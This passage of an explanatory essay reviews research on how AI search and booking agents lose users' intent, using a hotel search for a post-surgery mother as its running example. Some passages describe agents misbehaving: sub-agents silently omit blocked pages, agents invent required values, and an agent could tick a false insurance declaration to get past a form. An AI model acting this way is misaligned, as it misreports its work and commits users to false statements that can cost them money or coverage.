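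Results can also go missing before the agent reads them. Asudeh, Thirumuruganathan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Discovering the Skyline of Web Databases* that many sites select the results they return with their own ranking formula. If the formula favours large hotels on busy roads, the quiet ones may all come after the twentieth place, and an agent that reads only the first 20 of the 60 hotels will miss them. If the order were random, the agent would find 4 of the 12 suitable hotels on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.4%, a small risk for somebody who needs one room. Splitting the search avoids the ranking problem only if the fields can distinguish the records. Sheng and colleagues note that if more than $k$ records are identical in every field, the site can leave the same one out every time.

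The agent's harness may cut the results too. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes harnesses that trim each tool's output to a fixed budget before the model reads it. What gets lost depends on how the trimming rule fits the structure of the data. A rule that keeps the top of a list would remove the same hotels as a site that stops at 20 results. Other harnesses save long output to a file and let the model look up parts of it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested a version of this on 158 water chemistry questions, which agents answered using a simulator whose reports ran up to 846,800 characters. Agents given a table of contents computed the correct value about as often as agents given the whole report, but they gave it as their answer less often.

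Filtering the reply fails most seriously when the call changes something outside the agent. An agent can run a search ten times and discard nine of the lists without changing anything, but a booking takes effect before the agent has a reply to filter. Web standards also make this distinction. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026), a draft standard, defines a type of request that software can repeat automatically without the risk of half-finished changes. It contrasts this with POST, an existing type that carries no such assurance.

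In the model, reading and acting put opposite demands on a call. A search succeeds if $S(c)$ contains at least one acceptable hotel that the agent can recognise, and unsuitable hotels in the list only add reading time. For an act, $S(c)$ is the set of possible outcomes, and all of them have to be acceptable. Suppose the agent books a "standard double" at a hotel with 30 such rooms, 10 of them facing a main road. If the hotel assigns rooms at random, the mother has a one in three chance of a noisy one. The agent knows that she needs quiet, but it can't see the 30 rooms or choose one. A refundable rate helps, because the user can cancel, but by then the quiet hotel down the road may be full.

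An agent should therefore do as much as it can by reading before it acts. It can make up for much of what a search form cannot express by searching widely and filtering the results carefully. But if a booking form has no way to request a room "away from the road", the agent has to rely on somebody at the hotel reading the notes field or answering the telephone.

### A lucky result and a faithful call

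Suppose the agent filters by price, books the first hotel on the list without opening its page, and happens to get one of the 12 suitable ones. The mother is comfortable and the user is satisfied. But if the first hotel listed is random, an agent that always books this way will fail four out of five users. According to Ao and colleagues, a planner can stop with a guaranteed correct action only if that action is right in every situation consistent with what it has read. This agent has read almost nothing, so its booking falls far short of that condition. Its poor handling of the request is better evidence than the acceptable outcome for deciding whether to delegate the next booking.

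In the opposite case, the call is faithful but the result is bad. The agent ticks "accessible" and chooses a hotel whose page mentions a level entrance, but the mother finds the six steps. If the site ignored the tick box, this is execution loss. If the site applied the filter correctly but the hotel had described itself wrongly, the loss is expressive, because the form could select hotels listed as accessible but had no way to ask for hotels that actually were. In both cases, the agent's record shows a ticked box followed by an unsuitable hotel.

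Such failures can be wrongly blamed on the model. Yang and colleagues studied failures in real coding sessions and found that the software between the model and the program had caused more than half of them, but judges who saw only the agents' records blamed the model 95.1% of the time. To find the real cause, they replaced the program that would have run each command with one that only reported what it received. They then replayed recorded runs with a single layer repaired to see whether the failure went away. Developers can do this on a machine they control, but seldom inside someone else's booking site.

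## Shortening a request into search words

An agent looking for the mother's hotel will probably start with a web search. A search box accepts any text, but the agent usually types far less than the user wrote. Several studies published in 2026 recorded what agents typed.

### From a conversation to queries

The agent first decides whether to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3 searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Giving one OpenAI model another's search instructions changed how often it searched, but the model itself had a larger effect.

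An agent usually writes some reasoning before it writes a search query. For the hotel, it might reason that the location rules out most places and write "hotels near St James's Hospital Leeds". It can also send several queries at once, such as "Leeds hotel lift level access" and "quiet hotel Leeds reviews". The results come back as titles, web addresses and extracts. The agent reads them, perhaps opens a page or two, and writes another query if it needs one.

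Parallel queries can draw only on the conversation and what the model learned in training, because the model writes them before any results come back. A later query can also use words from pages that earlier searches returned. The harness has some influence on whether an agent sends queries in parallel or one at a time. For example, *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a research agent to search only once per turn and to refine its queries from earlier results. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent parallel queries in their own apps, while Claude sent one at a time. When they used the same companies' models through APIs, only GPT-5.3 still sent queries in parallel.

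### What four chatbots typed

Most of Amani and colleagues' findings come from real chat histories, which people requested from the four companies under European data protection law and then donated. The collection contains 171,264 conversations from 613 users. When a prompt led to a search, the median number of queries ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok.

Nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 words, and almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. People typing into a search engine themselves typically use two to four words. The hotel message has about 90 words, so a typical query could include perhaps a tenth of them.

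The researchers also traced where the query words came from. In the first round of searching, about 80% appeared somewhere in the conversation history and about 30% in the user's latest prompt, with some appearing in both. An agent that looked only at the latest message would miss a lot, such as a knee operation the user mentioned an hour earlier. In later rounds, some words came from search results, but mainly on Grok. On ChatGPT and Claude, most new words still came from the conversation.

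These figures resemble precision more than recall. They show that most of what the agents typed came from the user, but not how much of the user's request the agents included. An agent that searched only for "hotel Leeds March" would score 100%, even though it left out the user's requirements about stairs, noise, refunds and budget.

Amani and colleagues also report that queries became more specific from one round to the next. A language model rated each query from 1 to 5 on how precisely it stated a time, a place and an entity (the thing the agent was looking for). Each pair of consecutive queries scored 1 on a dimension if the rating rose, and 0 if it stayed the same or fell. The average therefore measures how often agents added detail, but not how often they dropped it.

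The entity scale is also a poor measure of needs like the mother's. It gives a category with a description, such as "Italian restaurant", a 2 and a named business, such as "Starbucks", a 3. Replacing "quiet step-free hotel" with the name of a hotel chain would therefore count as more specific. The place scale suits this request better, because "near St James's Hospital" scores higher than "Leeds".

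### How queries change between searches

In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed a much larger record, the 14.44 million requests received between June and December 2025 by DeepResearchGym, a search service for research that outside agents use. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions, each meant to cover one task. Almost half the sessions had only one query. In a sample of sessions with two to ten queries, a language model sorted each change from one query to the next into one of four types. The hotel examples here are invented.

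| Type of change | Example | Share of changes | Overlap between the two sets of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | "hotel Leeds" to "hotel Leeds with lift" | 22% | 23% |
| Generalisation | "quiet hotel Leeds with lift" to "hotel Leeds with lift" | 9% | 23% |
| Exploration | "hotel Leeds with lift" to "serviced flat Leeds with lift" | 37% | 7% |
| Repetition | "step-free hotel Leeds" to "Leeds hotel step-free" | 32% | 78% |

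Generalisation, the rarest type, is the one that removes a requirement. This doesn't have to lose any of the user's intent. For example, leaving "quiet" out of the search may be the better choice if the agent can check noise levels itself once it has the results.

Repetition made up about a third of changes in fact-finding sessions, rising to 42.68% by the ninth step, but only 18% in sessions that called for comparison or analysis. The agents may have been stuck, or they may have been checking an answer. It's unclear from the log which, because it records neither the users' prompts nor whether the agents succeeded. A repeated query mostly returned the same pages.

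The shares are approximate for two reasons. The researchers grouped queries into sessions partly by similarity of meaning, so an abrupt change of direction may have been counted as a new session. More than half of the requests came within ten seconds of the previous one, and some of those may have been sent in parallel rather than in response to what the agent had read.

Even a reworded query may return few new documents. *ITER* (2026) examined 26,482 runs of one research agent that received ten documents per search. All ten were new in the first search, but on average only 6.6 were new in the third and 3.9 from the eighth onwards. *DeepStress* (2026) deliberately gave agents worse documents. Some agents responded to irrelevant pages by searching for exact phrases in quotation marks, while others hardly changed their queries.

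People and search agents reformulate queries differently. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents with figures from a 2006 study of human search logs. After a query, people most often started a new search, asked for more results from the same query, or rewrote it substantially. The agents most often stopped, rewrote the query substantially, or went back to a query from earlier in the run. They added or removed words only in the first few steps, then tended to alternate between new attempts and old queries. People usually give up after two or three reformulations, but one agent run reached 186 queries.

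The comparison is loose because the human figures are 20 years old, and one person's session could mix several tasks while each agent run had a single question. The agents also used small open models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the models behind current chatbots. Still, their tendency to return to old queries barely changed with a better search engine. Bates's human searchers often changed a query because they now wanted something different. The agents' question was fixed, so their changes reflect only how they were trying to answer it.

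### Where the new words come from

Ning and colleagues also measured how often the new words in a query had already appeared in text the search service had returned. For each pair of consecutive queries, they calculated the share of words found only in the second query that had occurred in any results up to that point. The average was 54%, or 49% when they counted only the most recent results.

The 54% includes many repeated queries with little or nothing new in them. A pair scored zero if the second query added no words. Repetition averaged 21%, and the other three types together averaged about 70%.

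One reading of this is that agents learn the right vocabulary. Suppose an agent searches for "step-free hotel Leeds" and reads several pages that say "level access". It then searches for "level access hotel Leeds" and finds two suitable hotels that never use the word "step-free". The agent has found a better word for the same need. Human professionals do this too. In the sessions that Spink and Saracevic recorded, 11% of the search terms came from relevant items the search had already found.

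The other reading is that agents drift towards whatever the index contains. The same agent might read several pages that say "accessible" and "city centre" and then search for "accessible hotel Leeds city centre". It may then find hotels that have a hearing loop but also a flight of steps, on a busy street far from the hospital. Both queries would score 100% on this measure, because all their new words came from the results. The user normally sees only the agent's answer, and so can't object to the change.

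Some of the 54% may be neither learning nor drift. Any page about hotels is likely to contain "lift" and "parking", so an agent could add those words without having read it, and the study doesn't estimate how many matches would occur by chance. A new word may also have been in the user's request all along, because the log doesn't include the request and a word counts as new if it is missing from the previous query. In the donated chats, where the researchers could see the conversation, few of the new words on ChatGPT and Claude came from results. This is a reason to doubt that those two drift much, but it does not rule it out. Ning and colleagues say that a match does not prove that the retrieved text caused the change.

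To distinguish learning from drift, a researcher would need the user's full request and a judgement on whether each new search word brought the results closer to that request.

### A novel searched for as a film

An agent can also distort a request when it can write as much as it wants. Some agents split a task among sub-agents, which are copies of a model that see only what the lead agent writes to them. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested whether delegating in this way helps with looking up facts. Their questions covered the release years of books, the ages of Nobel Prize winners, countries' economic growth rates, and the launch years of products. Each question asked about several items, which an agent could look up separately.

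Four models from 2025 answered the questions: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. Each worked in four set-ups. In the first it had no search tool, and in the second it searched the web itself. In the third it could answer from memory or delegate, and in the fourth it had instructions to delegate every part. Half of the test sets covered facts from before the models' knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends, and the other half covered later facts. These are the average accuracies:

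| Set-up | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53% | 1% |
| One agent that searches | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

Delegation made almost no difference to scores on older facts but lowered them by about ten percentage points on newer ones. The results varied a lot by model. On recent books, GPT-5 fell from 91% when it ran its own searches to 60% with forced delegation, whereas Qwen3 did better with forced delegation in six of eight tests. Having too few searches is unlikely to explain the drops, since the delegating set-ups could run more in total.

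The lead agents' wording is part of the explanation. *The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, but GPT-5, as lead agent, asked its sub-agent about "the most notable film or short film titled exactly 'The Calamity Club'". The sub-agent came across the novel three times in its search results, but it was looking for a film. It guessed 1913, and the lead agent gave that as the answer. For another 2026 novel, *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 asked for the release year of Lord Huron's song of that name, and the sub-agent correctly replied 2015.

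Under forced delegation, when GPT-5 told a sub-agent what type of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for the 2026 books. When it searched for itself, the figures were 91% and 63%, and a wrong guess did less damage because the agent reading the results could still see the user's question.

The users in this test had also left out that the titles were books. As Stojanovska and colleagues quote the question, they asked for "the release year for each of the following" and then listed the titles. That omission is elicitation loss, and the word "novels" would have prevented the mistake. But the lead agent made things worse by replacing an open question with a definite wrong one. It may have done so partly because it was instructed to make each part "self-contained", and a bare title hardly looks like a complete question.

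The channel to the sub-agent accepts free text, so the lead agent could have passed on the title alone or pasted in the user's whole message. In the terms of the set model, a perfect call was available. The expressive loss was therefore zero, and all the distortion the lead agent added was translation loss. An agent can garble a request even when the interface isn't narrow, so when one sends a bad call to a hotel site, somebody has to check whether a better call was possible before attributing the error to the site's few fields.

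Translation loss can also come from adding words. Suppose a user wants a hotel for their mother, who doesn't use a wheelchair, and the lead agent tells a sub-agent to find "a wheelchair-accessible hotel near St James's Hospital". The sub-agent might reject a quiet hotel with a level entrance and a lift because its bathroom doors are too narrow for a wheelchair.

Some of the lost accuracy came from blocked web pages rather than rewording. Pages were often blocked, and sub-agents did not always tell the lead agent. On items with blocked pages, agents that searched for themselves still got about 73% right, compared with 54% under forced delegation. When the researchers told sub-agents to report blocked pages, GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates under forced delegation rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it reached alone. With the same instruction, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from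 73% to 64%.

Banning guesses altogether would also rule out helpful ones. For a book called *Sebring*, the lead agent correctly added the author's name, Kristen Ashley, which helped the sub-agent find the right work. The test was small, with only 100 recent books, and covered only simple, unrelated facts.

### When a short query loses something

An agent can send short queries without losing the user's intent. For example, it might send "hotels near St James's Hospital Leeds", "Leeds hotel level access", "quiet hotel Leeds reviews" and "Leeds hotel free cancellation March". Each query leaves out most of the user's message, but together they cover nearly all of it. The agent also still has the message when it reads the results, so it can check the price even if no query mentioned it.

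How much an agent shortens a question also depends on whether the question can be split into separate searches. Pezzuti and colleagues gave agents one set of questions that averaged 16 words and combined several facts. The 7-billion-parameter agent's queries for this set averaged about 8 words. For another set, where the questions averaged 6 words, its queries were about as long as the questions.

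A better sign of trouble is that the searches never found what the agent needed. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 830 difficult questions for which people had already marked the useful documents. An agent's accuracy closely followed the share of those documents that its queries found, with a correlation of 0.99, though across only six agents. Accuracy did not follow the number of searches. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, typically ran 14 per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, ran 33. No style of query was decisive either.

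Liu and colleagues also sorted each wrong answer by whether the agent had found a document sufficient to answer the question. Five of the six agents had not found one in 52% to 64% of their errors. In the remaining errors, the agent had the evidence but still answered wrongly, and longer queries would not obviously have helped. Similarly, if a suitable hotel was on the agent's list and the agent passed over it, the search words did not cause the mistake.

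A failed search doesn't prove that the query lost the user's intent, because the document may be hard to find with any words. *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that comes closer to proof. An agent looking for a musician typed "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", and the search engine returned pages about video game studios. The agent's reasoning made clear that it wanted a composer and suggested that the genre was progressive house, but the engine never received that reasoning. Chen and colleagues built an engine that takes the reasoning as input along with the query. One agent's accuracy was 66% with the new engine, compared with 49% with the model it was based on. But they had also retrained the engine, so not all of the gain can be attributed to recovered intent.

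A cleaner test would change only the words. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) does this one stage earlier, with the question the user gives the agent. It takes a complete question $q$ and removes its limits on scope, its technical terms or the user's preferences to make a vaguer version $q_r$. It then scores the agent's answers to both versions against the complete question:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_q\left[S(a(q_r); q) - S(a(q); q)\right]$$

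where $a(\cdot)$ is the agent's answer, $S$ is its score and $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over questions. A negative $\Delta$ means that the missing detail made the answers worse.

A researcher could use the same method to test an agent's search words. They would keep the user's message and the search engine fixed, add "level access" back to the query, and judge both sets of results against the whole message. If the longer query leads the agent to suitable hotels it would otherwise have missed, the shorter one lost part of the intent. If the agent finds the same suitable hotels either way, leaving the words out did no harm.

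## Boolean searching: one query language, different searchers

If an experienced travel agent finds a quiet hotel with level access that the AI agent missed on the same booking site, the site's few fields can't be the reason, because both had the same ones. Medical librarians and language models are a close equivalent, since both write queries for the same database in the same restrictive language, and researchers have measured how much each misses. Because the interface is the same, a difference between them points to translation loss rather than the limits of the language.

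The searches are for systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a narrow medical question. In *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026) note that reviewers have to publish their queries, and that a missed study can lead to a wrong conclusion about a treatment.

### How a Boolean query works

A Boolean query joins search terms with AND, OR and NOT. For a review of sleep after knee replacement, a query on PubMed, a large database of medical research, might look like this:

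```
("knee replacement"[tiab] OR "knee arthroplasty"[tiab])
AND (sleep[tiab] OR insomnia[tiab])
```

The tag `[tiab]` limits a term to titles and abstracts. OR joins synonyms for one concept, and a study needs to contain only one of them. AND joins the concepts, so a study has to match both lines.

In an invented example, 40 relevant studies exist and 14 of them use only the word "arthroplasty". A query without that word can return at most 26 of the 40, a recall of 65%, and the searcher sees no sign of the other 14. Each added concept can exclude more relevant studies. If each line matches 90% of the relevant studies and the misses are unrelated, two lines combined with AND match 81% and three match 73%. Searchers reduce the risk by adding MeSH (Medical Subject Headings) terms, a controlled vocabulary for labelling articles by topic regardless of their wording.

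The query language barely limits what a searcher can retrieve. Someone who already knew all 40 studies could join their titles with OR and retrieve almost exactly those. But searchers don't know which words authors chose in unseen studies, which is the vocabulary problem again.

### The same prompts, three times

In *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the titles of finished reviews and asked it for PubMed queries. On 72 reviews of diagnostic tests from CLEF, a standard test set, the reviewers' original queries had an average recall of 0.83. ChatGPT's queries averaged 0.13 from a plain request and 0.50 when the prompt included an example of a good query. Even with the example, 55% of the MeSH terms ChatGPT used did not exist.

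The following year, Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation*, ran the prompts five or ten times each on newer GPT models and on open ones, and got much worse results. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, put the best average recall in that reproduction at 0.15 on CLEF and traced most of the conflict to a missing check. The 2023 researchers had discarded malformed queries and asked ChatGPT for new ones. Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues ran every query the models produced, and many retrieved nothing.

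For the reassessment, Wang and colleagues automated the check. Every bracket had to close, the operators had to be in a valid order, and the query had to return between one and a million records. A model whose query failed could try again, up to 20 times. With the example prompt, one version of GPT-3.5 had a recall of 0.14 in the 2024 study and 0.51 in the reassessment. The check requires no medical knowledge and doesn't test whether a query fits its question, so any agent's harness could include a similar one.

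Even with working queries, the best model, OpenAI's o1, reached a recall of only 0.65, compared with 0.84 for the reviewers' manual queries. Recall also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a single plain sentence as the prompt, o1 reached only 0.43, and Llama 3.1 ranged from 0.19 to 0.58 across prompts. GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3.5 with every prompt. PubMed and its query language were the same throughout, so they cannot explain this variation.

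### A requirement nobody stated

One topic in the reassessment was a review of human immune responses to rabies vaccination, whose title ended with "A systematic review and dose-response meta-analysis". The manual query had a recall of 0.95, and o1's query had a recall of 0.82 with slightly better precision. The queries from GPT-4, Zephyr and one of the Mistral models found no relevant studies because they accepted only systematic reviews or meta-analyses. The query from one version of GPT-3.5 required a term such as "dose-response" and had a recall of 0.03.

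These models treated a description of the review's method as a requirement for the studies it should include. An agent would make a similar mistake if it searched for hotels whose pages mention knee surgery. The query language didn't cause the error, since the query would have been valid and shorter without the clause.

### Training on what a search returns

Librarians learn partly by seeing what their queries retrieve. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBool*, gave a model similar feedback. They took Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and had it write queries for 32,794 published reviews. PubMed ran each query, and the model received a reward that depended on recall $r$ and precision $p$:

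$$F(r,p) = M r + M r^{\alpha} \log_{101}(1 + 100p)$$

Here $M$ sets the size of the reward. The factor $r^{\alpha}$ means that precision adds little to the reward until the query finds most of the relevant studies. The logarithm gives more weight to gains when precision is low, so raising precision from 1% to 5% adds about 15 times as much as raising it from 51% to 55%. A query that returned nothing received a heavy penalty. As Wang and colleagues explain, PubMed tries to repair faulty queries, so an empty result usually means invented terms or contradictory logic.

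These are the results on the CLEF reviews:

| Searcher | Average recall | Average precision | Records returned | Reviews with recall above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' own queries | 0.85 | 2.1% | 14,327 | 79% |
| AutoBool | 0.84 | 5.0% | 818 | 51% |
| OpenAI's o3, untrained for the task | 0.75 | 8.8% | 663 | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.03 | 6.1% | 59 | 0% |

Training raised the small model's recall from 0.03 to 0.84 with the same query language, so nearly all of the earlier loss was translation loss. Some of it came from queries that simply didn't work. Before training, the model produced a working query for only 42% of the reviews, even with ten attempts at each.

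AutoBool's average recall nearly equals that of the reviewers' queries, but the reviewers' queries exceeded 90% recall on 57 of the 72 reviews, while AutoBool did so on only 37. Since the reviewers' overall average was 0.85, their queries for the other 15 reviews must have averaged 0.64 or less. Staudinger and colleagues found that the CLEF collection doesn't supply its queries in PubMed's format, and converting them may have damaged a few. For someone writing a single review, who cares about recall on that topic, the reviewers' queries were clearly more dependable.

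The reviewers' queries also returned about 13,500 more records per review than AutoBool's, but on average found less than one extra study for every hundred relevant ones. Whether that is worth the extra reading depends on how much a missed study matters. The trade-off was more extreme in the 2025 reassessment, which used a smaller test set. Joining GPT-3.5's queries for each review with OR gave a recall of 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the manual queries, but reduced precision to 0.02%, compared with 3.4%. High recall alone is therefore weak evidence that a searcher has translated a request well.

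### The reported recall of 0.9

*Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* by Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026) reports an average recall of 0.90, higher than the reviewers' figure on CLEF. Their system uses GPT-4o-mini in steps to state the review's objective, extract the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome, turn these into concepts, list keywords for each, and join them with AND and OR.

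The 0.90 average excludes every search with recall below 0.2. Over all 81 reviews the average was 0.87, still a good result, with perfect recall on 62 reviews and zero on three. But Nasser and colleagues had removed reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 citations, which probably made the set easier. They also gave the model the finished review's title and abstract, though nobody could have written that abstract before the search. They did not report precision or run the reviewers' own queries for comparison.

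In the study, the system's average recall was 0.62 when it started from another team's summaries of the patients and treatments, and 0.87 when it wrote its own statement of the objective and its own summaries. The later steps were the same, so much of the loss occurred in the summaries, before the model chose any search terms.

### Is the comparison fair?

The list of relevant studies gives the reviewers an advantage because, as Wang and colleagues warned in 2023, the relevance judgments were based on the original queries. A model gets no credit for finding a study that nobody has judged. Suppose the reviewers' query finds 50 relevant studies, while a model's query finds 40 of those and 10 other relevant studies that nobody has judged. The measured recall is 1.0 for the reviewers and 0.8 for the model, although each found 50 of the 60 relevant studies.

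This may have affected some of ChatGPT's worst results. On six reviews where its queries did badly, about 95% of the documents they returned were unjudged, compared with 64% for the original queries. These documents may have been irrelevant, or some may have been relevant studies that the reviewers never saw.

Clarke and Smucker (2026), in *Boolean queries are all you need?*, measured how much such gaps can matter on a collection of web pages. An agent's ten best results scored 0.53, where 1 is ideal, when unjudged pages counted as irrelevant, and 0.69 after a language model judged those pages. The extra judging found 438 highly relevant pages that the original judgments had missed.

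The bias inflates the reviewers' recall, but the models did miss relevant studies. With a recall of 0.65, o1 failed to find about a third of the studies known to be relevant. The true gap between o1 and the reviewers is probably smaller than 0.19, but how much smaller can't be known without judging whether the studies o1 found are relevant.

Another bias may favour the models, because the test reviews and their queries are public and a model may have seen the answers in training. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues also tested AutoBool on 1,000 reviews published after Qwen3's training data ended. Its recall there was 0.70, close to o3's 0.69 and well below its own score on CLEF. But the newer test counted every study cited in a review's results section as relevant, which is only a rough guide, so the lower score doesn't prove that the model had memorised CLEF. The newer test also had no manual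 queries for comparison.

The searchers also had different amounts of information and time. *Automatic Boolean Query Formulation for Systematic Review* describes specialists who work from the review's written protocol, talk to the research team, and repeatedly test and revise their queries. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can take weeks. The models in the early studies mostly had a title, and they could revise a query only if it failed to run. Some of the gap is elicitation loss, because the model never received what the specialist learned from the protocol and the team. To isolate translation loss, researchers would have to give both searchers the same protocol and let both see their results before settling on a query.

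In *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search*, the commentator aarontay (2026) judged that models were still not reliable enough to replace expert searchers. That fits the CLEF figures. But all the models in these systematic-review tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of which mistakes to look for than of how often the newest models make them.

### When the language changes too

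*A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (Achkar, Gollub and Potthast, 2026) uses a set of 1,212 computer science reviews to compare searchers and interfaces on the same collection of titles and abstracts. The reviewers' Boolean queries had a recall of 0.34, while GPT-4.1-mini's had 0.10. A search engine that accepts ordinary language and matches by meaning reached 0.70 when given the review's title and objective.

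Changing the searcher within the Boolean language made a difference of 0.24, and moving from the reviewers' queries to the other engine made one of 0.36. But precision fell from 35% to 6%, and the engine could return up to 1,000 documents from a collection of only about 100,000. The researchers had also simplified the reviewers' queries to run on titles and abstracts, removing controlled vocabulary and operators that only certain databases support. Achkar and colleagues attribute most of the reviewers' low recall to that simplification, which added expressive loss to queries that experts had written well.

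### Agents that see their results

Clarke and Smucker's agent could revise its queries after reading the results, as specialists do. It used GPT-5.5, with up to 100 model calls per topic, and could search only with a Boolean engine. It scored 0.69, compared with 0.62 for a standard engine that matches meaning and up to 0.82 for systems that used language models to reorder their results. Clarke and Smucker argue that Boolean search fell out of general use because untrained people found the queries hard to write, and that language models don't have that difficulty. Their test supports this for finding ten good pages, which is much easier than finding every relevant study.

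*Search, Inspect, Fetch* by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the difficulty has gone. Their agents answered questions by writing Boolean queries, which filtered the pages before an ordinary engine ranked them. A query could require a word in a page's title, for example, or a date within a range. Adding this filter improved accuracy in all nine combinations of ranking method and test collection. Yet between 37% and 54% of the agents' searches matched nothing, because the agents had set too many conditions at once. The system then relaxed the query and returned the pages that met the most conditions.

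## Forms, menus and filters

PubMed accepts almost any combination of words, so a skilled searcher can get far more out of it than a clumsy one. Better wording doesn't help with a booking form, which accepts only the answers its designer thought of. If a user wants "a room she can reach without a flight of stairs", an agent can type that into a search box, though the results may be poor. With a drop-down menu, the agent may have to choose from "standard", "superior" and "accessible".

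Forms also have required fields. If the booking requires the guest's mobile number and the user didn't give one, the agent has to get the number, abandon the booking or invent a number, as models sometimes do with API parameters they cannot know. Other fields are already filled in. Suppose the checkout page opens with a cheaper, non-refundable rate selected. An agent that leaves this default in place has chosen that rate, even though its log shows no click on the setting, and the user will lose the money if the surgeon keeps the mother in hospital.

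An entry in a form can also commit the user to something. A bad search wastes a few seconds, but pressing "Book" makes a contract, and ticking some boxes makes a statement of fact with legal weight. Suppose a site offers travel insurance to anyone who confirms that no traveller has had surgery in the past year. If one has, an agent that ticks the box to get to the next page makes a false declaration, and the insurer could later refuse a claim. *FormGym* (Toles, Song and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents that fill in paperwork, recommends that agents only suggest signatures and that a qualified person proofread every form before submitting it.

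### Two steps but not a flight of stairs

Suppose a physiotherapist now says that the mother can manage two steps but not a flight of stairs. The site's only question about access is "accessible: yes/no". Some hotels have a level entrance, some have one or two steps and some have a flight. She could stay at the first two kinds, but neither answer describes exactly that group.

If the question is part of the booking form, the hotel will read the answer as a statement about its guest:

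| Answer | What the hotel would probably conclude | What the answer hides |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | She needs an adapted room, perhaps for a wheelchair | She walks and can manage two steps |
| No | Any room will do, including one on the second floor without a lift | She can't climb a flight of stairs |

If the agent answers "yes", the user may get the hotel's only adapted room, which could be next to the bar, and a guest who uses a wheelchair may have to go elsewhere. If it answers "no", she may arrive to find her room at the top of a staircase, through no fault of the hotel.

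The better answer depends on what the site does with it. When "accessible" is a search filter, the agent should leave it off and read the listings, because ticking it removes hotels with one or two steps. When it is a request to the hotel, "yes" is safer, because answering "no" could put her in a room she can't reach, and she can still use a room with more adaptations than she needs. If the agent gives the same answer in both places, it will get one of them wrong.

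Leaving the box unticked may not help either. Many forms store an unticked box as "no", so the hotel can't distinguish a guest who has no difficulties from one whose agent skipped the question.

### Cases that fit no category

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) describe an ideal classification system as one that sorts everything by consistent principles, has no overlapping categories, and has a place for every case. None of the working systems they examined met all three conditions. Designers often add a residual category such as "other" for cases that don't fit elsewhere. This makes the list formally complete, but the cases in that category may have nothing in common except that the list had no specific place for them.

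The yes/no question has no residual category, so the mother has to go under one of the two answers. Anyone who later counted the answers could not tell that she fitted neither. The effects can be far more serious. Bowker and Star also write about apartheid South Africa, where the state assigned everyone to a racial group and could put people in a different group from their relatives.

One of their main examples is the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors and statisticians use to code illnesses and causes of death. It has two kinds of residual category. "Not otherwise specified" means the record lacks detail, while "not elsewhere classified" means the record has the detail but the list has no code for it. An agent needs to make the same distinction. If it doesn't know whether the mother can manage steps, it can ask the user. If it knows she can manage two, asking again won't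 help, because the form has nowhere to put the answer.

### Filter conditions in the search box

Most tests of shopping agents measure whether an agent can use a site's controls when a suitable control exists. In *DeepShop*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 150 requests for products on Amazon. They took 50 requests from older tests and had GPT-4o write new ones in five product categories. GPT-4o then made the requests harder over several rounds, each time adding a product attribute such as a colour, a filter such as a minimum customer rating, or a sorting preference such as lowest price first. It also scored the results separately for each kind of requirement. An agent completed a task only if it met every requirement.

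| System | Attributes | Filters | Sorting | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 13% | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| SeeAct | 52% | 22% | 20% | 11% |
| WebVoyager | 41% | 38% | 24% | 16% |
| Browser Use | 36% | 34% | 31% | 32% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53% | 44% | 53% | 30% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 60% | 46% | 59% | 30% |

SeeAct found a product with the right attributes in 78 tasks but met every requirement in only 16. Browser Use got the attributes right in 54 tasks and completed 48. Both ran on GPT-4o, as did Agent-E and WebVoyager, so the differences among these four come from the software around the model. The scores for the two deep research systems are less certain, because people evaluated them on only 30 requests. GPT-4o's judgments about filters matched a human judge's 80% of the time.

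In four of the tasks that Lyu and colleagues illustrate, the agent typed filter or sorting conditions into the search box, although the page had separate controls for them. An agent would make the same mistake if it typed "under £120" into a hotel site's keyword box instead of using the price filter. This is translation loss, since a better call was available. Another agent was searching for cameras costing $100 to $300 but had no way to drag the price slider. It clicked "Go" without moving the slider, so the filter had no effect. A person could have set that filter, so the limit was in the agent's tools, not in the site.

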